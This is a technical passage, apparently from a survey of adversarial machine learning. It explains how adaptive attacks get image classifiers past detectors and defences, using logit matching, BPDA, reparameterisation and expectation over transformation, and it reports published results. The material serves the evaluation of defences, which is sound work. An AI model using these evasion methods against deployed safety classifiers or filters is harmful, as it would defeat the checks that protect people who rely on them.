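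Sabour and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to a network's inner layers. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes it, their attack makes the values $\phi_l(x')$ at a chosen layer $l$ resemble those of the target image:

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x_t)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Everything the network computes from that layer onwards then matches too, including the label and any detector statistic that uses only those later values. Earlier layers and the pixels do not match, so a detector that examines neighbouring pixels could still detect an anomaly.

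An attacker can use targets other than a single random image. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) compared several targets on medical images, with pixel changes of at most 1/256. One attack matched the features of a random guide image, and another chose the guide whose features were already closest. The paper's own method fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to clean features and moved the attacked image's features towards it. Every attack weakened the detectors, and the fitted distribution worked best. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) includes logit matching among the losses its search program tries, and notes that the same loss can use inner layers or class probabilities.

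An adaptive attack can fail because it imitates a badly chosen target. *PASA* (2024) describes a detector that uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The paper's adaptive attack pulled the attacked image's logits and attribution map towards those of the original image. A detectable difference remained, which *PASA* attributes to the conflict between keeping the wrong label and resembling the original image. But much of that conflict comes from the choice of target, since the original image's logits give the correct label. Imitating a clean image from the wrong class would have been a harder test of the detector.

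### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues built their detector on the expectation that random noise partly undoes an attack by shifting the network's outputs back towards the original class. They expected this because, at a budget of 8/255, a PGD image's distance from its original was only about 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other image in the dataset. Noise did shift the outputs this way, but usually not enough to make the original class the top prediction again, so the detector tests for a shift in the logits rather than a change of label.

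Write $c$ for the predicted class and $i$ for any other class. The detector adds many random draws of noise $\delta$ to the image and computes how much class $i$ gains on class $c$ on average:

$$\bar\Delta_{c,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_c) - (z(x)_i - z(x)_c)\big].$$

The detector rejects the image if this gain exceeds a threshold $\tau_{c,i}$ for any $i$. Because some classes are easier to confuse than others, Roth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of classes and first standardise the gain, using its mean and standard deviation on clean images. They draw 256 samples for each type and strength of noise and take a majority vote over the noise sources.

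On CIFAR-10, with a Wide ResNet classifier, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and flagged only 0.2% of clean ones. In tests on a smaller network, the detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. This stability isn't evidence of robustness, because extra steps don't help an attack evade a detector that its objective ignores.

Roth and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averaged the loss at each PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the image. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defence's random draws. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried taking gradients through the detector's statistic, but that was less effective. They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade it.

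Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by rearranging the statistic into two terms:

$$\bar\Delta_{c,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_c\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_c - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The confidence term, $s_2$, is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ without noise. The noise-sensitivity term, $s_1$, is the average lead under noise with its sign reversed, so it is large and positive when noise often puts class $i$ ahead. Their sum is how much noise reduces the lead on average. For a clean image, the two terms nearly cancel.

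The table works through some invented numbers, with a threshold of 3. For the attacked images, class $i$ is the original class.

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise | $s_1$ | $s_1 + s_2$ | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 6 | −6 | 1 | accepts |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | −18 | 12 | rejects |
| Smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4 | 4.1 | rejects |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | −25 | 5 | rejects |
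| Logit matching | 7 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 2.5 | accepts |
| Logit matching with EOT | 7 | 6.5 | −6.5 | 0.5 | accepts |

PGD makes $s_2$ abnormally large because it optimises for a bigger lead. A smallest-change attack keeps $s_2$ near zero, but its images are so close to the boundary that noise pushes them back across it, which makes $s_1$ large. Adding EOT to PGD lowers $s_1$ by making the wrong label survive noise, but the objective doesn't limit $s_2$. In the example, noise reduces the lead of 30 by only a sixth, but that reduction is 5, well above the threshold. A successful image must roughly match a clean one in both confidence and stability under noise.

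Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the code that Roth and colleagues had released. Logit matching alone, which controls $s_2$, fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. It did worse with ten because more sources give more chances to flag a clean image, so it needs looser thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate.

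They then applied EOT to the matching objective, which also controls $s_1$. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean images, and the classifier was still wrong every time. Roth and colleagues had already used EOT, but on a loss that rewarded excess confidence.

### An independent test, and retraining the detector

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached the same result separately. Instead of one target image, they used averages over all the images that the classifier assigns to class $t$. With $h_t$ for the average logits of those images and $h'_t$ for their average logits under noise, the attack minimises

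$$0.25\,\|z(x') - h_t\|_2 + 0.75\,\|z(x'+\delta) - h'_t\|_2 .$$

They also built a stronger detector to attack, a small neural network that learns to separate clean images from attacked ones using an image's logits and its average logits under noise. The table gives the share of attacked images each detector caught on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, at one noise level and a 5% false-positive rate. The first two attacks run PGD on the C&W loss, set to produce high-confidence images.

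| Detector | C&W loss | C&W loss averaged over noise | Logits matched to class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of Roth and colleagues | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained network | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

The middle column supports Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. Averaging over noise halved the statistical test's detection rate, but the trained network still caught almost all the adversarial inputs, so the logits must have remained abnormal in some other way. Matching removed most of what the network had learned to recognise.

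A defender could respond by training the network on the new attack. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, the network caught 62.7% of the matched images at the same false-positive rate. They then added the detector's own loss to the matching objective, and detection fell to 1.7%. Finally, they alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The resulting network caught 83.1% of images from the original matching attack but only 2.9% of those from an attack aimed at the new network.

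They conclude that no statistic of the logits can detect adversarial examples. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they cover one ordinarily trained classifier and small detectors trained on 1,000 attacked images per round. Still, retraining a detector helped only against the attack used in its training.

### Other detectors that look for unusual images

The generative classifier of Li and colleagues was harder to attack. For each class, it draws random hidden vectors and tries to reconstruct the image and its label from them. Its detector compares the predicted probabilities with the average for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if they differ too much.

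Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in each class score, the label-reconstruction term, varied much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, with 100 random draws instead of the usual 10, and cut accuracy to below 5% on MNIST (at a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

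Minimising the detector's score directly was slow and failed. Matching the logits that the classifier reconstructs to those of a clean image from another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version works on features from a separate, pretrained network rather than pixels, so matching those features instead was easier, and it succeeded every time.

On MNIST, each attacked image succeeded about 90% of the time. The classifier's random draws make it mislabel clean images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same clean image repeatedly until the classifier mislabeled it. To separate the effect of this randomness from real robustness, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which left the model's accuracy unchanged. PGD on the label term then succeeded every time if it stopped as soon as the detector accepted the image.

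Hu and colleagues' detector, described earlier, combines a noise test for closeness to the boundary with a step-count test for excess confidence, on the idea that an adversarial image can't pass both. Tramèr and colleagues searched the line between the original and a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, made with 100 PGD steps, for a blend that did pass:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x .$$

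Trying 1,000 values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack at every check. It also missed some solutions, since the $\alpha$ needed could be below 0.0001. A binary search was faster and more precise. If the blend is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the search lowers $\alpha$ to move the blend back towards the original. If the blend is close enough to the boundary but unstable, the search raises $\alpha$. If it fails both tests, the attack starts again from a new $x'$. The paper prints the two updates the other way round, which would move the blend in the wrong direction. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

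Hu and colleagues' detector counted attack steps to estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary, but its version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when two classes nearly tie, so the number of steps depended heavily on the gradient's size as well as on distance. Tramèr and colleagues expect that the standard version of PGD, which uses the sign, would have worked better.

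High confidence gives an image away to some detectors but helps it past others. Ma and colleagues studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which they estimate from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between an image and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log (r_k / r_i)}.$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is large when a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. Ma and colleagues found larger values for attacked images, and trained a simple classifier on the LID at every layer to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. They argued that the classifier was hard to evade because an attack that penalised LID never succeeded, though they did not intend it as a defence.

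Athalye and colleagues attributed that failure to the optimisation. The gradient moves the image relative to its current neighbours, but a low score may require different neighbours. The same problem may explain why including the LID score sometimes made attacks on GeoDetect easier to detect.

One attack generated high-confidence adversarial images against the classifier alone, with a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) reports that training the detector on attacks of varied confidence does not solve the problem, because the resulting detector performed poorly at every confidence level.

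Later results on detectors that use inner layers are mixed. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) took 1,700 adversarial images that its detector had caught and attacked the system again, treating "detected" as an extra class. Only 16.5% then evaded detection, compared with 25.7% for a detector that uses distances from each class's distribution. But the paper acknowledges that combining attacks on the classifier and the detector remains difficult, and feature matching is one way around this.

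*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tested several detectors that measure distances between features, each with a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on fresh clean images. None resisted an attacker who could take gradients through it. An attack on one detector also evaded a closely related detector it had not targeted. The attack changes images heavily while the classifier keeps its original label, so the attacker did not also have to cause a misclassification, as with usual adversarial examples.

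### When the classifier is adversarially trained

Logit matching may work only against ordinary classifiers, which is the strongest objection to it. Tramèr and colleagues say it would probably fail against an adversarially trained one. They cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), in which Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tried to match one image's last-hidden-layer features to another's while limiting the $\ell_2$ change. On an ordinary ResNet-50, they came close to the target's features with an image that still looked like the original, but on an adversarially trained one they needed a change much larger than the budget used in training. When they removed the limit, the image came to resemble the target to a person.

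This makes close feature matching unlikely within a small budget, but it doesn't show that matching logits is unlikely. A ResNet-50 has about two thousand values in its last hidden layer, and many different sets of values give the same logits. The attacker also needs only a wrong label and a score below the detector's threshold, not an exact match.

Adversarial training does not prevent misclassification either. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained Wide ResNet correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% of PGD images. A detector would have to catch the images responsible for this drop of about 32 percentage points, and confidence might be a weaker signal for detecting them. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that such networks produce much lower top logits and smaller gaps between the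 top two, which may leave PGD less room to create an abnormally large gap.

Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with a robust classifier and whether an attack that included $s_2$ directly would do better than logit matching. The later tests of matching described above targeted other detectors, so they do not answer either question.

The closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who adversarially trained one detector for each class. Maximising a detector's score without limiting the perturbation produces a recognisable image of its class, much as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. Tramèr and colleagues' targeted attacks, described earlier, did not match features and left the two versions of this defence with robust accuracies of 11% and 37%. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage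 point. Because of this small drop and the defence's simplicity, they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

Even so, 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because each detector learns to give low scores to attacked images from other classes but is never trained on attacked images from its own class, so nothing keeps the true class's score high during an attack. They suggest training every detector on attacked versions of every image.

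## Attacking through non-differentiable parts: obfuscated gradients and BPDA

Even an objective that describes success exactly is useless to PGD if its gradient is zero, random or wrong. Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for when a defence has no gradients that help an attacker, although adversarial examples may still exist. A network can develop this property in training, for instance by learning weights whose gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds.

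Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because a component such as rounding has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked passed its outputs through $\log(e^y)$. This is mathematically equal to $y$, but computing it gives unstable gradients, and removing it broke the defence.

Defences that draw random numbers at test time produce stochastic gradients, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. Attackers handle this by averaging gradients over draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

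Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 50 steps scales the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks about 70,000-fold by the time it reaches the image and is too small to use. If each step scales it by 1.2, it grows about 9,000-fold and is too large.

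Detectors can have any of these problems. The final decision to accept or reject is a hard threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at $\tau$, where it doesn't exist. An attacker usually avoids this by working on the score $s(x)$ instead, but some scores also contain hard steps, such as a majority vote, a count of attack steps, or the rounding of colour values in feature squeezing. If a detector counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its label, its score changes only in whole numbers. If the score uses distances to the neighbours, a gradient exists but can be misleading, as it was in the direct attack on local intrinsic dimensionality. A detector that denoises an image and compares the result with the original may need dozens of passes through a network to compute one score.

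### A real forward pass and an approximate backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues proposed for shattered gradients. Its simplest case is a preprocessor $g$ that changes the image only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$. Let $F$ be whatever the system computes afterwards, either the classifier's loss or the detector's score. By the chain rule,

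$$\nabla_x F(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u F(u)\big|_{u = g(x)},$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. If $g$ rounds or compresses the image, this matrix is zero or undefined. But $g$ returns roughly what it receives, so the attacker replaces its derivatives with those of the identity function, and the matrix drops out:

$$\nabla_x F(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u F(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

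The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the gradient of the rest of the system at the preprocessor's output, and uses that gradient to update the original image.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose a detector takes a single number $x$, rounds it to the nearest 0.1 to get $u$, and computes the score $4u - 1$. The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in $x$ usually doesn't change $u$. BPDA computes the gradient as if the rounding were the identity, which gives 4, so an attacker who wants a lower score decreases $x$. The table shows two steps of 0.04, and its last column gives the score without any rounding.

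| $x$ | $u$ | Real score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

The first step doesn't change the score, and the second lowers it by 0.4. PGD with the true gradient would never have left 0.52. Rounding and the identity have similar values but completely different derivatives. The identity's slope is more useful to the attack because it describes how the score changes over distances longer than one rounding step, which is how far an attack travels. If the budget were only 0.05, however, $x$ could not fall below 0.47 and the score would stay at 1.0 whatever the attacker did. A zero gradient therefore doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

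The general method applies to any component $c$, anywhere in the system. The attacker finds a differentiable stand-in $\tilde c$ with $\tilde c(x) \approx c(x)$, runs the real $c$ forwards, and uses the derivatives of $\tilde c$ on the way back. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which uses the same device outside security, gives a common way to program it:

$$c^{\dagger}(x) = c(x) + \big(\tilde c(x) - \mathrm{stop}[\tilde c(x)]\big).$$

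The function "stop" makes the software treat a value as a constant when it differentiates. The bracketed term is always zero, so the output is exactly $c(x)$, but the derivative comes only from $\tilde c(x)$. In the example above, an input of 0.52 gives $0.5 + (0.52 - 0.52) = 0.5$, with a slope of 1.

Athalye and colleagues found that the attack is much weaker if it uses the stand-in in both directions and so targets a smooth version of the system. This version of the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. The toy detector illustrates a possible reason. If its threshold is 0.95, an attacker who has removed the rounding sees a score of 0.92 at $x = 0.48$ and stops, but the real detector scores that input at 1.0 and rejects it. BPDA keeps the real component in the forward pass, so it computes each gradient at the values the defence actually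 produces and checks success against the real system. The stand-in therefore introduces errors only in the direction of each step. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA still often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

The size of the approximate gradient also matters when the detector's score is one term in a weighted sum, because an approximation that is ten times too steep has the same effect as a weight $\lambda$ that is ten times too large.

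### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA and their other techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers had set. The other two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks did not disprove their robustness claims.

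EOT broke the two randomised defences among the seven, and high-confidence adversarial images broke a third, the local intrinsic dimensionality detector. Breaking the other four required BPDA, reparameterisation or both.

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers attacked their defence with a gradient method built for such discrete codes, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

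$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/10,\ 0),\ 1\big),$$

which turns 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives back the original code. (The paper prints the operation as rounding down, which would give zeros.) With this on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and to zero at the full one.

Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Training on images from the designers' weaker attack had not made the network robust to a stronger one. In the original results, images made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the supposedly stronger white-box attack, which was an early sign of the problem.

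Guo and colleagues proposed five ways of transforming an image before classifying it, and the best kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they ran. Two of these, reducing the number of colour levels and JPEG compression, change an image very little, so Athalye and colleagues replaced them with the identity function when computing gradients. Another transformation drops random pixels and fills them in again, and another rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Both are random as well as non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT to attack them. Against the strongest of the defences, the attack made the classifier output the chosen target class every time, at the smallest perturbation budget in Guo and colleagues' paper.

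PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to search within the perturbation budget around the input for a more probable image, and then classifies that image. Song and colleagues, who designed it, claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks through the whole system because the search makes gradients vanish and takes a lot of computation to differentiate. BPDA replaces the search with the identity function on the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. The identity was probably a good approximation because the search only considers images close to the input.

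### Reparameterising an optimisation loop

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, has no such limit. It uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a vector of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify $x$, the defence runs gradient descent from several starting points to find the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The designers attacked it by differentiating through all those descent steps. Even with no limit on the size of the change, this attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest classifier and under 5% for the strongest. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues inferred that the long series of descent steps had ruined the gradients.

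Reparameterisation removes the loop from the calculation. Let $g$ be the defence's optimisation loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged,

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

and searches over $z$ instead of over images. For any image of the form $x' = h(z)$, the defended system computes the same thing as the classifier alone, so the attacker only has to differentiate $h$ and the classifier. For Defense-GAN the obvious choice of $h$ is the generator itself. An ideal search, given an image the generator can produce, would return that same image. The attack therefore minimises

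$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label and $c$ is a weight. It starts from the $z$ that best reproduces the clean image.

The attack always succeeded against an ideal version of the defence on MNIST. It ran 50,000 steps per image in under a minute, and the average change per pixel rose only from 0.0019 for the undefended classifier to 0.0027. The same construction would be a problem for a detector that rejects images it cannot reconstruct accurately, because an image that the loop leaves unchanged has no reconstruction error.

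But the real Defense-GAN resisted these images. Its search is imperfect and often moves an image away from the one the generator could have reproduced exactly, which removes the attack's effect. Athalye and colleagues then applied BPDA to the real search, with the identity as the stand-in, and reduced accuracy to 55%, the partial success among the seven. The defence's principle had failed completely. In practice, an error in its own optimisation protected it, and the attack could only partly compensate for that error.

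### When BPDA is the wrong tool

BPDA needs a differentiable approximation of the component it replaces, and some components have no obvious one. Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all activation to make gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues tested a setting that keeps one output in ten. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, which changes the input to every later layer.

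Tramèr and colleagues plotted the true class's lead over its nearest rival along a random direction. The lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant over a very short distance and then jumped to a new level, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was correct on each small piece but unrelated to the direction that would help the attack over the whole budget. PGD with 400 steps did not reliably make progress and seemed to find adversarial images by chance.

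They replaced the gradient at one point with an average over the surrounding region. At each step they drew random perturbations $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255, the size of the budget, and used each one with both signs:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla L(x+\delta_j,\, y) + \nabla L(x-\delta_j,\, y)\Big], \qquad M = 20{,}000.$$

This averaging largely cancels the individual jumps and leaves the shared trend. After 100 steps on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The activation had therefore destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. The formula resembles EOT, but the defence is not random, and the attacker adds noise only to smooth an erratic function. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether some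 smooth approximation of the activation would have let ordinary gradient descent succeed too.

Averaging gradients works only if the individual pieces have a slope. In the rounding example every piece is flat, so the average of 20,000 gradients would still be zero. The attacker can instead estimate a slope by comparing scores at two points. The score is 1.4 at $x = 0.62$ and 0.6 at $x = 0.42$, a difference of 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of 4, the same as BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues make this point about a network with very finely rounded logits. Its gradients are zero or undefined, but an attacker can still use differences between nearby outputs to choose a direction.

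The gradient-free evaluation of k-winners-take-all relied on transfer attacks, which are made on a separately trained copy of the network. These attacks are often weak because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues describe BPDA as a favourable case of transfer, in which the attacker replaces the system with a nearly identical one that is easier to attack.

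### Choosing the stand-in

A good stand-in should match the real component closely and have useful gradients, but these aims can conflict. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes this trade-off in general terms, and rounding is an example. A smooth staircase can match the rounding function arbitrarily closely, but its steps flatten as the match improves, until its gradient is as useless as the original's. The identity function matches rounding less closely but has a more useful gradient.

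Recent work has mostly studied this choice on purifiers, which clean an image before classification. The results apply to a detector only if it contains a similar component. Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it in many small steps. Differentiating through those steps takes a lot of memory. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking only five of them for one 2 GB model took up to 25 GB. Evaluators have therefore often treated the whole process as the identity, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) did when testing its defence, SSNI.

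Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why using the identity on the backward pass fails against diffusion purifiers. Filters and JPEG return an image close to the original, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images. They used ImageNet-style images, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They generated every adversarial image against one purifier, a diffusion process shortened to three denoising steps, then tested the images on other purifiers. With the identity on the backward pass, the attack succeeded on 77.6% of images behind a simple averaging filter but only 15.8% behind DiffPure, a widely studied diffusion purifier. When they backpropagated through the three steps instead, the rates rose to 94.2% and 63.6%, and the attack took 2.3 minutes per image instead of 2.2.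 Against SSNI, success rose from 64.0% to 91.2%.

The three-step process is a stand-in that resembles the real component but takes less compute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already used shorter denoising in this way. Resemblance matters, because when Wang and colleagues built the attack on the averaging filter instead, it succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. None of these attacks ran the target purifier while building the image, so the success rates probably understate what full BPDA, which runs the target on the forward pass, could achieve with the same stand-in.

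An attacker with enough computing time may not need an approximation. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through whole purification runs. Their method, called checkpointing, stores the image after each step but none of the network's intermediate values. On the backward pass, it recomputes and differentiates one step at a time, passing the result to the previous step. The graphics processor memory needed does not grow with the number of steps, but the running time roughly doubles. The table compares this method with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Both attacks averaged gradients over 20 random runs, and Du and colleagues averaged the final prediction over 50 runs.

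| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | Under BPDA | Under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The energy-based model refines an image over as many as 1,500 steps, and ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150. Du and colleagues retrained the model with smoother activations before taking exact gradients, so the 6.1% figure was measured on a modified version of the published defence. Under BPDA, though, the two versions had similar accuracy, at about 50% and 54%.

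These results cast doubt on evaluations that depend on BPDA alone for white-box gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification defence, reports 66.23% average accuracy across attacks in three norms, using up to 200 BPDA steps to strengthen the attack. Extra steps help when gradient errors vary between steps and average out, but they help much less when the stand-in is wrong in the same way every time. In Du and colleagues' attack on DiffPure, 100 steps of BPDA lowered accuracy by less than 8 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for exact gradients.

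Exact gradients are not always best either. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image-compression defences that use the codec's own gradient, the identity, or the gradient of a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, trained to imitate the codec. Most of these defences are neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. JPEG has no usable gradient of its own, so its entry in the column for the codec's own gradient comes from a smooth version.

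| Codec | No attack | Codec's own gradient | Identity | Trained U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

An evaluator who used only Hyperprior's own gradient would have concluded that the attack did nothing. Räber and colleagues confirmed that this gradient was worthless by replacing it with random noise, which left accuracy about the same. For HiFiC, however, which was trained to produce realistic detail, the model's own gradient worked best by far, and using the identity instead left almost four times as many images correctly classified. The ranking also changed with the budget. At 8/255, the U-Net overtook ELIC's own gradient, lowering accuracy to 5.0%, compared with 9.0% for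 ELIC's gradient.

The attacks in this comparison ran for only 10 steps, which may have put the approximate gradients at a disadvantage. More steps strengthened the attack even with exact gradients. When Räber and colleagues attacked the high-realism CRDR codec with its own gradient on a smaller sample, accuracy fell from 36.1% after 10 steps to 19.2% after 400.

Spiking neural networks have the same problem. Their units send all-or-nothing pulses, so even training requires a stand-in for the derivative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the same stand-in used to train it can make the network look safer than it is. The paper's evaluation tries several stand-ins on each image until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adjusts the stand-in to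 each unit's internal state.

The identity is still an easy first attempt, and it sometimes works even on a loop. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) used it to bypass an optimisation procedure and found a large drop in accuracy that ordinary gradient attacks had missed. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) replaced a soft-thresholding step, which shrinks values towards zero, with the identity and found about the same robustness. That alone would be weak evidence that the original gradients were sound, because the identity might have been a poor choice. The paper also found that the network's computed gradients agreed with differences between nearby outputs, which is better evidence.

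## Attacking random detectors with expectation over transformation

BPDA alone is not enough against a detector that draws random numbers at test time, because even an exact gradient applies to only one draw. For example, a detector might shift each image by a few random pixels before scoring it. A change that lowers the score after a shift of two pixels may raise it after a shift of three, so an attacker who computes one gradient per step keeps undoing earlier progress.

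EOT avoids this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to make physical objects that a classifier mislabels from many angles. Athalye later used it with different colleagues against random defences.

### Exchanging the gradient and the expectation

Let $r$ stand for everything the defence draws at random, such as noise, a shift or the choice of units to switch off. Let $\ell(x', r)$ be the attacker's loss for that draw, which can combine the classifier's loss with the detector's score. The attacker maximises the average loss,

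$$\mathbb{E}_r[\ell(x', r)] = \int \ell(x', r)\, p(r)\, dr,$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability density of the draws. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, but the gradient can move inside it:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_r[\ell(x', r)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_{x'} \ell(x', r)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x'} \ell(x', r_i).$$

The attacker makes $N$ draws, computes a gradient for each and averages them. This average is an unbiased estimate, so its expected value equals the true gradient for any $N$.

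The exchange holds under three conditions:

- The distribution of $r$ does not depend on the image.
- For almost every draw, the loss has a gradient at $x'$.
- Near $x'$, the loss for each draw changes no faster than some rate, and the average of that rate over draws is finite.

Ordinary networks with added noise usually meet all three.

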